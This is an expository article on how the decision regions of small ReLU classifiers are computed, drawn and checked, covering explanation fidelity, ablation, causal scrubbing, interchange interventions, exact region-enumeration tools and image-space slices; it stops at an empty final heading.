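# Decision boundaries of small neural classifiers: how they are drawn, explained and checked

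## Decision regions, and what an explanation of them is checked against

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a picture of a handwritten digit as one of the ten numerals, or a pair of measurements from a blood sample as "healthy" or "ill". This divides the space of possible inputs into decision regions, each made up of all the inputs that get the same class. The decision boundary is where regions meet, and a very small change to an input there can change its class.

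Most neural networks in use have too many inputs for anyone to see their decision regions whole. The regions of a network with two inputs can be drawn on a sheet of paper, and the researcher often knows the rule behind the training labels, having written it. This makes small networks convenient for testing explanations of neural networks, since an explanation can be compared with the drawn regions and often with the rule.

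### From scores to regions

A neural classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and chooses the class with the highest one. The logits are usually then converted to probabilities, which preserves their order and so doesn't change the decision regions. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs where at least two classes tie for the highest probability. An input with logits of 5, 2 and 2 for classes A, B and C is inside A's region, because B and C tie only for second place. With only two classes, the classifier chooses A if the logit of A minus the logit of B is positive and B if it is negative. The boundary is where this difference is zero.

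Layers of neurons compute the logits. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. In small networks this function is usually ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce the error on labelled examples.

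Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and one hidden neuron, h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Let the logit of A be h and the logit of B be a constant 0.5. Where x₁ + x₂ is below 1, the neuron is off, the logit difference (A minus B) is −0.5, and the answer is B. Where x₁ + x₂ is above 1, the difference is x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, so the decision boundary is the straight line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 separates two linear regions. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the same ReLU neurons are active, so that the whole network reduces to one linear formula plus a constant. The formula changes at this line, but the answer is B just to either side of it.

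More neurons give more linear regions and more elaborate boundaries. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) show a network that separates a disc of points from the ring around it. The boundary is made of straight pieces and bends only where it crosses a line at which an earlier neuron switches on or off. One can compute every piece exactly for a network this small, but the possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, so listing them all soon becomes impractical.

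### The rule, the network and the explanation

Any claim to have explained such a network involves three functions, which are easy to confuse because they often give the same answers. The labelling rule, R, produced the training labels. The network, M, was trained on those labels. The explanation, E, is a simpler description of what the network computes, how it computes it, or both. If E is precise enough to assign a class to every input, one can compare any two of these functions by their agreement, which is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, to which both assign the same class.

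Suppose R labels an input A when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.6, and training produced the one-neuron network above, whose boundary is at 1.5. Someone looks at a plot and offers the explanation "A when both inputs exceed 0.75". If inputs are spread evenly over the square from 0 to 1, we can work out the areas by hand.

| Comparison | What it measures | Agreement in the example |
|---|---|---|
| M with R | accuracy of the network | 95.5% |
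| E with M | faithfulness of the explanation to the network's behaviour | 93.75% |
| E with R | recovery of the rule | 97.25% |

The explanation fits the rule better than it fits the network it is supposed to describe, so anyone who checked it only against the rule would overestimate its accuracy.

Papers often call the middle comparison fidelity. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines it as one minus the probability, under a given distribution, that the explanation and the model disagree. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues study how to copy a model by querying it. They note that accuracy and fidelity differ whenever the original is imperfect, because a faithful copy should reproduce its mistakes. The same holds for explanations. Some explanations, such as lists of important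 input features, cannot make predictions in place of the model. For these, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds more varied definitions of fidelity. Most involve perturbing the input and measuring the change in output, and these measures can conflict.

"Ground truth" can mean either the labelling rule or the network's own behaviour. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses the second sense, in which the true explanation consists of the features that actually influence the prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. An explanation that doesn't match the rule may therefore be an accurate report of a bad model. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) lists this possibility among the weaknesses of scoring explanations against a ground truth. It can also be possible to explain how a network works without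 being able to recover the rule. The AI researcher Stephen Casper set a public challenge to recover a secret labelling rule from a trained network. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he recounts that the winners explained how the network worked and argued that nobody could feasibly work out the rule from it.

The three comparisons constrain one another. Let M match R on 95% of inputs and E match M on 96%. With two classes, two disagreements cancel: where M contradicts R and E contradicts M, E is back at R's answer. So E differs from R exactly where one of the two pairs disagrees and the other does not. If the 4% on which E misdescribes M lies entirely inside the 5% on which M is wrong, only 1% is left over and E matches R on 99% of inputs. If the two sets do not overlap at all, they add up to 9% and E matches R on 91%. Every other case falls between. (With more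 classes the limits are the same, although two disagreements no longer have to cancel.)

In both extreme cases, the explanation is 96% faithful to the network. When it matches the rule 99% of the time, it leaves out four fifths of the network's errors, because it gives the correct answer where the network does not. When it matches the rule 91% of the time, it reproduces every one of the network's errors and adds some of its own elsewhere. Somebody who wants to know where the network fails should therefore prefer the explanation that scores worse against the rule.

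### Where agreement falls short

An explanation can agree with a network on most inputs and still reveal little about its boundary. If a network gives one class on 97% of the data, then "always that class" agrees with it 97% of the time and describes no boundary. In the example above, "always B" would score 87.5%, which makes the proposed explanation's 93.75% less impressive. Measuring agreement within each class reveals the problem, since the constant answer scores 100% on the common class and zero on the rare one. Even when class imbalance does not inflate the figure, an explanation with 90% agreement is wrong one time in ten, and the user does not know which time, as *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) stresses.

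The figure also holds only for the distribution of inputs on which it was measured, since two functions can agree on all the data and differ elsewhere. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks with two layers, each 3k neurons wide, that return a non-zero value on at most one input in pᵏ, where p is the number of values each component of the input can take. With 256 values, as in an ordinary image, and a width of nine, that is at most one input in about 16.8 million. A million random trials would probably all return zero, and "always zero" would pass as a perfect explanation. Access to the weights does not settle the matter in general either, because deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, which means that no fast method is known.

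Ordinary training produces a milder version of that deliberately perverse construction. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, a type of network for sequences, to predict closing brackets in nested strings with 20 kinds of bracket. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets feed into a prediction, keeping as few as four dimensions. On strings whose nesting pattern had occurred in training, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from it. A different simplification slightly outperformed the original on deeper nesting. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) concludes that an explanation should predict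 behaviour under controlled changes of distribution as well as on the examples that suggested it.

An explanation can match a network's output on every possible input and still be wrong about how the network computes it. For example, two networks can compute "exactly one of the two inputs is 1", for inputs that are 0 or 1, in different ways. One computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁), with a neuron for each way in which the inputs can differ. The other computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which counts the ones and cancels the total when there are two. The explanation that the network counts the ones is correct only for the second. Both networks give the same outputs on all four inputs, so finding out which method a network uses requires intervening inside it.

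### Tests of mechanism

The oldest of these interventions is ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation (the value it passes on) with a fixed value or one unrelated to the current input, and observing what changes. Researchers use it to support claims about circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly produce some behaviour by themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit carries activations from a corrupted run.

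The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the neuron's value. Suppose a neuron h has the value 4 on every input, and the logit difference is h + x − 4, with x between −3 and 3. The boundary lies at x = 0. Setting h to zero moves it to x = 4, beyond all the data, so the classifier gives the same answer everywhere. Yet the neuron carries no information about the input, and replacing its value with its average, or with its value on another input, changes nothing. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for using the value from another input, called resampling, because this keeps the values a neuron normally takes and removes only their connection with the current input. An average can be a value the neuron never takes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the metric and the reference distribution as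 further choices that affect the result and that papers often leave implicit. Ablation also shows less than its users sometimes suggest. It can establish whether a network uses some piece of information but not how, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research built on resampling, tests a more specific claim. It replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the explanation, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that one unit represents whether the first number exceeds 3. Its activation on (5, 6, 7) should then be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 both exceed 3. Suppose the unit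 is a neuron computing max(0, x₁ − 3), which gives 2 for the first input and 5 for the second. The swap is harmless if later layers use only the fact that the value is positive, but if they compare it with a threshold of 4, the swap can change the answer, and the hypothesis is incomplete. The full procedure makes all the permitted swaps together, working back from the output, and gives random activations to the parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis.

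This test is hard to pass. For a small transformer that sorts strings of parentheses into balanced and unbalanced, the group's hypotheses preserved 88% and 84% of performance, where 100% is the intact network and 0% corresponds to shuffled labels. A combined, more detailed hypothesis preserved 72%. A wrong explanation can still pass, because the method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can give too high a score to an explanation that omits a component working against the behaviour. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later suggested that few people had adopted it partly because it made their explanations look bad, which he thought they deserved.

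Causal scrubbing swaps internal values that should make no difference to the output if the explanation is right, while an interchange intervention tests whether a swap has the particular effect the explanation implies. The intervention copies an internal value from the network's run on a "source" input into its run on a "base" input, then compares the output with the one the explanation implies for that combination. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

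Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network should return "true" only when both inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and returns "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1 is positive. It is right on all four inputs. The natural explanation is that h₁ stands for the first input, h₂ for the second, and the output requires both. This can be tested by running the network on a base input, (0, 1), with h₁ replaced by its value from a source input, (1, 0). The explanation implies "true", because both variables are now 1, but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and returns "false". To return "true", it also needs the small contribution each neuron gets from the other input. Over both neurons and all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, six of the 32 swaps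 fail, so interchange accuracy is 81.25%, although the explanation agrees with the network on all four unmodified inputs. A single training step on such a swap raised interchange accuracy to 100% without changing any of the four answers.

In larger networks the variable may not sit in one neuron, so researchers fit a map that locates it in some combination of neurons and perform the swap there. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. In one of their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on a grammatical task they could not perform.

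Restricting the map to linear combinations does not remove the problem, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features*. Suppose a language model had an extra neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but has no outgoing connections and so cannot affect anything. A map can still pick out a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A swap along that diagonal uses the neuron's gender signal to shift the direction that controls the verb, so that "the man next to the counter" continues with "are". The test result then implies that the model chooses the number of the verb by gender, which is false by construction. The same team found such spurious features in trained language models, on grammatical agreement and on two-digit addition. An explanation that specifies particular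 neurons before the test, as in the two-input example, avoids this problem because the map cannot then choose a diagonal direction.

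## A two-input network whose regions can be drawn exactly

Exclusive or, usually written XOR, is the rule "exactly one of the two inputs is 1". Subtracting 0.5 from the output of the hand-built network above that counts the ones turns that network into a classifier for any pair of numbers:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5

The answer is class 1 where the score is positive and class 0 where it is negative.

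### Three linear regions and two boundary lines

Both neurons depend only on the sum of the inputs, s = x₁ + x₂. The first switches on at s = 0 and the second at s = 1, so two parallel diagonal lines divide the plane into three linear regions.

| Region | Active neurons | Score | Where the score is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| s below 0 | none | −0.5 | nowhere |
| s between 0 and 1 | h₁ | s − 0.5 | s = 0.5 |
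| s above 1 | h₁ and h₂ | 1.5 − s | s = 1.5 |

The decision region for class 1 is the strip between the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, with class 0 on either side. The four XOR inputs have sums of 0, 1, 1 and 2, which give scores of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the network classifies all four correctly.

Two neurons have four on/off combinations, but only three occur here. For h₂ to be on while h₁ is off, the sum would have to be above 1 and below 0 at once. Sattelberg and colleagues work through a nearly identical network and give such impossible combinations as part of the reason the number of regions does not simply double with every added neuron.

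The output layer defines a single straight line, h₁ − 2h₂ = 0.5, in the plane with axes h₁ and h₂. As s grows from 0, the point (h₁, h₂) moves along the horizontal axis to (1, 0) and then turns upwards towards (2, 1). The line crosses this path at (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.5), and each crossing corresponds to one boundary line in the input plane. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) similarly describes the boundary of a much larger image classifier as a single flat cut in the final layer that the earlier layers fold many times.

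### What four correct answers leave open

XOR is defined for only four inputs, and (0.4, 0.4) is not one of them. A natural extension is to round each input to 0 or 1 first, which turns this point into (0, 0) and gives 0. The network gives 1, because the inputs sum to 0.8 and the score is 0.3.

On the square from 0 to 1, the rule "round, then XOR" gives class 1 in the top-left and bottom-right quarters. The network's strip contains both of these quarters, plus half of each of the other two. The rule agrees with the network at all four corners, but on only 75% of inputs if they are spread evenly over the square. For those inputs, it explains the network no better than "always class 1", which also agrees on 75% because the strip fills three quarters of the square.

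Other strips also fit the four labels equally well. If we replace the 0.5 in the score with any constant c between 0 and 1, the network still classifies all four points correctly, and the strip runs from s = c to s = 2 − c and fills 1 − c² of the square. That is 99% of the square for c = 0.1 and 19% for c = 0.9. The other hand-built XOR network uses the difference between the inputs instead of their sum. With 0.5 subtracted as before, it gives class 1 only where the inputs differ by more than 0.5, in two triangles at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). It agrees with the original strip on half of the square.

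### One formula for each region

The same case-by-case calculation works for any ReLU network. Suppose that on some region the output of one layer is Ax + c, where x is the input to the whole network, A is a matrix and c is a list of constants. The next layer has weights W and biases b. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on in this region and a 0 for each that is off. The next layer's output is then A′x + c′, where

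A′ = DWA and c′ = D(Wc + b).

The calculation starts from the input (A is the identity matrix and c is zero) and ends with the output layer, which has no ReLU and so needs no D. In the middle band of the XOR network, D keeps h₁ and sets h₂ to zero, so the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. In the upper band, D keeps both, and the score is (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5, which simplifies to 1.5 − x₁ − x₂.

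The formula also gives the distance to the boundary. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) divides the absolute value of the score by the length of its gradient (the list of its slopes in each input direction). At (0.4, 0.4) the gradient is (1, 1), so the distance is 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. This only works if the nearest point on the zero line lies in the same region, as it does here, at (0.25, 0.25).

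A region with one on/off pattern can differ from a region with one linear formula. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has two patterns, one on each side of zero, but it computes x on both sides. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call regions with one on/off pattern "activation regions" and show that they are always convex (a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it). For typical weights, the number of activation regions is almost the same as the number of regions with one linear formula.

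### Cutting up a polygon with SplineCam

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) uses the per-region formula to draw a network's regions and boundary exactly, up to rounding error. It works on a polygon in a two-dimensional input space, or on a flat slice through a larger one.

1. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. Calculate where these lines cross one another and the edges of the polygon.
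2. Connect the crossings in order along each line, then trace the closed loops. Each loop surrounds one piece of the polygon.
3. For each piece, calculate A and c. A neuron in the next layer with weights w and bias b switches where w·(Ax + c) + b = 0, which is again a straight line within the piece.
4. Cut the piece along these new lines, and repeat for each later layer.
5. In every final piece, find where the output score is zero. These segments together form the decision boundary.

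For the XOR network, the line s = 1 divides the unit square into two triangles, and the line s = 0 only touches the square at a corner. The score is zero on two segments, one from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5) in the lower triangle and one from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1) in the upper triangle.

Adding a second hidden layer makes the lines bend. Suppose the first layer computes max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), and a neuron in the second layer switches on when their sum is more than 1. The line where this neuron switches has three straight parts. Where both inputs are positive, it is the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where x₂ is negative, max(0, x₂) is 0, so the line is the vertical x₁ = 1. Where x₁ is negative, it is the horizontal x₂ = 1.

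*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which the line of one second-layer neuron closes into a ring. Three first-layer lines cut the plane into seven regions, and the ring passes through six of them, making 13. The paper also proves that, for almost all weights, the regions of a network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbours on average, or four in the plane, however deep or wide the network is. In the example, adding the ring raises the average from about 2.6 neighbours to 3.2. The regions that Humayun and colleagues measured in trained image classifiers had four corners on average. A complicated network therefore tends to have many simple regions.

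The computing time depends heavily on the network. For an untrained network with 8,002 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, Humayun and colleagues found 132,569 regions on a square slice in 134 seconds, or about a thousandth of a second per region. A thousand lines can cut a plane into at most 500,501 regions, but many of these lines cross outside the square or miss it. VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, took about seven minutes for 1,000 regions, roughly 400 times as long per region. The machine had eight graphics processors. The team replaced VGG16's max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, with simpler operations, so the result is exact for the modified network.

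### SkelEx and BoundEx

*SkelEx and BoundEx* (Pukowski and Lu, 2023) reaches the same boundary by tracking functions instead of lines. Its first algorithm, SkelEx, stores each neuron's function as a "skeleton", made up of the edges where the slope changes and the value at each corner. To apply a ReLU, it adds new corners where the function crosses zero, sets the negative values to zero, and merges neighbouring pieces with the same slope. To move to the next layer, it overlays the weighted skeletons and adds their values at every corner. The result is a score function for each class, all on the same set of tiles.

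BoundEx then splits each tile by which class scores highest and joins neighbouring pieces of the same class into decision regions. One can then classify a point by finding the polygon that contains it, without running the network.

Pukowski and Lu tested the method on toy data and on a balance-scale dataset, which they reduced to two inputs by multiplying the weight on each arm by its distance from the centre. Their networks reached about 100% accuracy. Many of the edges in the skeletons had no effect on the decision boundary, so a much simpler set of tiles would have given the same classifier. The method is practical only for few inputs, and their implementation handles only two.

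### Colouring a grid instead

It is much easier to run the network at regularly spaced points and colour each by its class. This needs no access to the weights and works for any activation function. Darlow and Storkey (2018), in *GINN*, used this method on a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained to predict whether the pixel at a given position in a picture of a bottle was black or white. They ran the network at every pixel position and marked where each neuron switched on or off. In their plots, the neurons' lines gathered at the corners of the bottle during training, and two lines that started far apart ended up nearly the same. A grid suited this task because the pixel positions were the only inputs that mattered.

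On a continuous square, a grid can miss an entire decision region. Take the XOR network's design, but shift the strip and make it narrower:

score = max(0, s − 1.03) − 2·max(0, s − 1.05) − 0.01

The network's output is positive only when s, the sum of the two inputs, is between 1.04 and 1.06, a strip that fills about 2% of the square. On a grid with points 0.1 apart, every sum is a multiple of 0.1, so all 121 points get class 0 and the picture has one colour. A grid with points 0.01 apart has 10,201 points and shows the strip as a single diagonal row of dots. An exact method calculates both edges of the strip directly from the weights.

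The exact picture can also prove that a class is absent, which a grid alone cannot do, however fine it is. A linear score on a convex polygon is highest at a corner, so if the score is negative at every corner of every linear region, no point in those regions belongs to class 1.

It is less clear how often this matters in trained networks. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, warn that sampling may systematically miss small regions near decision boundaries, but they cite earlier work for this rather than testing it. Sattelberg and colleagues add that some linear regions are too small to contain any data point. Missing such a region affects a picture of the decision regions only if the predicted class changes inside it.

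### How the number of regions grows with depth

Adding a second hidden layer to the XOR network shows why depth allows so many regions. As s goes from 0 to 2, the quantity u = h₁ − 2h₂ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The second layer has the neurons max(0, 2u) and max(0, 2u − 1), which are combined into a score exactly as before. While u rises, 2u goes from 0 to 2, which produces one strip of class 1 between s = 0.25 and s = 0.75. While u falls, 2u goes from 2 back to 0, which produces another strip between s = 1.25 and s = 1.75.

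Each further pair of neurons doubles the number of strips. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in all, give 512 strips and 1,024 linear regions between s = 0 and s = 2. A single hidden layer of 20 neurons can cut the plane into at most 211 regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves in general that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, but only polynomially with width when the number of inputs is fixed.

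Ordinary networks have far fewer regions than this maximum. Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper bound on the average number of regions in a network with random weights. The bound depends on the number of neurons and inputs but not on depth, as long as the weights and biases are reasonably well behaved. In their experiments on two-dimensional slices, the number started near half the square of the number of neurons, which would be about 200 for 20 neurons. It changed little while the networks were trained to classify handwritten digits, and it stayed of the same order of magnitude even when they were trained to memorise random labels.

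They explain that a neuron creates many regions only if its input crosses the switching point many times, which requires large or very well coordinated weights. In the folding network, this coordination is delicate. If the second layer used u instead of 2u, its second neuron would never switch on, and there would still be only one strip.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, found larger changes in much longer training runs. They trained a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons on randomly labelled random points in a square, and counted its linear regions exactly during training. The network started with about 1,151 regions in the square. With 500 training points, the number grew to 4,341 after 30,000 passes through the data. With 10,000 points, it fell to 41 after 50,000 passes, and plots of the decision regions showed no useful boundary. In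 a test with 5,000 points, changing the optimiser or the initial weights left the number below its starting value.

These results are compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's rule as a rough ceiling, which for 96 neurons is 96²/2, or 4,608 regions. They contradict the idea that a harder task makes a network use more regions. However, the relationship is not smooth, since 200 points led to fewer regions than 500 did. Random labels are also an unusual kind of difficulty, because there is no pattern to learn.

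### Exact methods for more than two inputs

With more inputs, the lines become planes and then hyperplanes, and tracing loops no longer works. Wei and colleagues instead use linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Starting from one region, their method finds a point well inside it, tests which of the region's faces lead to a neighbouring region, crosses them, and continues until it finds no new regions. It then repeats the search inside each region for the next layer. They prove that this finds every region within a bounded part of the input space. The method also handles convolutional and residual networks.

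*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) crosses faces in a similar way but divides the work among many processors. Regions from one layer do not overlap, so separate processors can subdivide them without exchanging information. The purpose is to prove that control systems are stable, which requires a list of every region. The team compared it with two other exact tools, RPM and Relucent, on a 64-core machine with a one-hour time limit.

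| Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | Hyperlyve | RPM | Relucent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 of 64 neurons | 734 | 4.6 s | 3.8 s | 36.5 s |
| 3 | 3 of 16 neurons | 31,168 | 5.2 s | 97.2 s | 71.5 s |
| 5 | 6 of 50 neurons | 39,835 | 8.0 s | 350.2 s | 1,212.3 s |
| 8 | 2 of 256 neurons | 6,370,164 | 940.2 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

Hyperlyve's advertised speed-up of more than 150 times was measured on the network with five inputs, against the slower of two competing methods. The speed-up over the faster method is about 44 times, and Hyperlyve is sometimes slower on the smallest networks. Still, it can list over six million regions in 16 minutes, which makes exact analysis possible for networks that were previously too large.

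No method that finds every region exactly can be fast for every network. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting the regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The difficulty comes from the number of inputs. A first layer of 32 neurons can divide a two-dimensional space into at most 529 regions and an eight-dimensional space into at most about 15 million. A network that reads small pictures of handwritten digits has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and at that size only slices of the input space can be drawn exactly.

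## Image classifiers seen through flat slices and maps

Small classifiers are usually tested on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and the boundary between two digits is a 783-dimensional surface. A drawing has only two dimensions. It can show either a flat slice through the space, with each point coloured by its class, or a map, in which a learned function assigns an image to every position on the page.

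People labelled the digits by eye, and nobody has a formula for the rule they used. Most of the images on a slice or map are unlabelled, so these pictures can show how a network behaves between labelled examples, or how two networks differ, but not how accurate a network is on the unlabelled images.

### A plane through three images

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be three images, written as lists of pixel values. Every point on the plane through them has the form

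x = x₁ + αv + βw, where v = x₂ − x₁, w = (x₃ − x₁) − tv and t = (x₃ − x₁)·v / v·v.

Subtracting tv makes w perpendicular to v, so the axes can be drawn at right angles without skewing the picture. The first image is at (α, β) = (0, 0), the second at (1, 0) and the third at (t, 1). To colour the picture, one runs the network at each point on a grid of α and β values.

Each point is a weighted sum of the three images, with weights that add up to 1. Inside the triangle, all the weights are positive and the result looks like a multiple exposure. Outside it, at least one image has a negative weight, so it is subtracted from the others.

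SplineCam, the exact method described above, can calculate where the boundary crosses such a plane and produce images from points on the boundary. Humayun and colleagues did this for a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Images on the boundary between tops and trousers had features of both, and the researchers took this as a sign of a good boundary. This is weak evidence, because any blend of a top and a pair of trousers has features of both.

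Their second example, the boundary between 2 and 3 in a digit network, is more informative. Some of the images on the boundary clearly looked like a 3, so the boundary was probably in the wrong place. The network also misclassified one of the 3s on this slice as a 2. Any path from that image to a correctly classified 3 has to cross the boundary, and a blend of two 3s will often still look like a 3.

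On the same slice through the digits, a fully connected network had 318 linear regions and a convolutional network had 8,814, although the convolutional network had slightly fewer parameters. A convolutional network applies the same small filter all over the image, so a single set of weights divides the input space in many places.

### Do two training runs produce the same regions?

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs never give identical networks. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) used slices to find out how much the decision regions change between runs. They trained each architecture several times on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "airplane". They then drew 500 random triplets of training images and classified 2,500 points on the plane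 through each triplet.

Somepalli and colleagues' reproducibility score is the share of these points that two networks classify the same way, averaged over the triplets, although they describe it as "intersection over union". To check the score, they also measured agreement on ordinary test images and on rotated, blurred or otherwise distorted ones.

| Architecture | Test images | Distorted test images | Slices |
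|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 (convolutional, very wide) | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| ViT (transformer) | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

All three measures rank the architectures in the same order. But two ResNet-18s that differ on only 4% of test images differ on 16% of the points on a slice, so test images alone make the networks look more alike than they are.

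Separate ViT runs also make some of the same mistakes. Each ViT classified about 75.5% of the test images correctly, and two of them agreed on 86.9%. Both can be right on at most about 75.5%, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 11%.

Networks with different architectures agreed less. On one plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the ViT and the MLP-Mixer consistently had a region for "automobile", which the convolutional networks did not. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and ViT make similar predictions on test data but draw dramatically different boundaries. The claim of similar predictions is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. ResNet-18 was right on 95.3% of test images and ViT on 75.5%, so the two must disagree on at least 19.8%.

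Agreement also depends on the training method. For ResNet-18, agreement on slices was 79.8% with the optimiser Adam, 83.7% with plain stochastic gradient descent, and 87.2% with the addition of a technique that favours weights whose neighbours also give a low error. A network trained to imitate another network's outputs usually matched that network more closely than one trained on the labels from the same starting weights.

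Width had a larger effect. The team trained ResNet-18s of different widths on data with 20% of the labels wrong, and counted the connected regions on 1,000 slices for each. Very narrow and very wide networks had few regions, which varied little between runs. At the width where the network could only just fit its training labels, the slices broke up into many small fragments that changed with every run. Mislabelled images lay right beside the boundary at this width, whereas in the standard network, about six times as wide, they sat in the middle of a region of their own. The wide network fits almost all the wrong labels with fewer regions, so fitting them does not require the fragments.

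In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) treat each training run as a random draw from a set of functions and compare the distribution of the logit gap, a measure of confidence. This can reveal a difference between two networks with the same accuracy. However, two networks can have the same distribution of gaps and be confident about different images, so the comparison complements the slices but does not replace them.

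### What a slice leaves out

A plane has no volume in a space of 784 dimensions, so even thousands of slices cover none of the space's volume. The slices also consist mostly of images unlike the data. Somepalli and colleagues let α and β run from −0.1 to 1.1, stretching the first axis if the third image would otherwise fall outside the picture. If t is between 0 and 1, the triangle between the three images fills 0.5/1.44 of this area, or about 35%. The other 65% of the points are images made by subtracting at least one photograph from the others. Agreement on slices therefore mostly concerns images that no camera would produce.

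Planes far from any real image are worse. When the team shuffled the pixels of three photographs and sliced through the results, the pictures were nearly uniform. On random noise, one convolutional network answered "bird" everywhere. They also prove that this must happen if the network's output changes slowly enough. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1 and the image has n pixels with values from 0 to 1. Let L be the most the output could change along the full diagonal of this cube, with proportionally smaller changes over shorter distances. Then the output for a random noise image is within t of the median with probability at least

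1 − L·exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

For a digit image and t = 0.1, the formula guarantees 92% if L is 5, only about 30% if L is 10, and nothing if L is 20, so the theorem explains the uniform pictures only for networks with a fairly small L.

A slice usually overstates the distance from an image to the decision boundary, because the nearest boundary point in the full space is usually off the plane. It never understates the distance. If the boundary is flat near the image, a randomly oriented slice through a 784-dimensional input space typically overstates the distance by a factor of √(784/2), or about 20. A slice through images of different classes is likely to overstate it less.

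Connected regions can also look separate in a slice. A vertical cut through the centre of a doughnut-shaped region, for example, gives two discs. The fragments that Somepalli and colleagues counted may therefore be joined outside the slice. They mention an earlier method that searches for a path joining two given points within a region, but it must solve a difficult optimisation problem for every pair. Separate regions cannot look connected, because any path within the slice is also a path in the full space.

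Humayun and colleagues followed two slices through the input space of a network as it learned to tell Egyptian cats from tabbies. Between the 100th and 150th pass through the data, the boundary suddenly moved and left the visible part of one slice, although the network still separated the two breeds elsewhere. They also found that the size and number of linear regions varied little between randomly oriented slices through the same point. One slice may therefore be enough to estimate how finely a network divides its input space, but not to locate its decision boundary.

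### How to make a decision map

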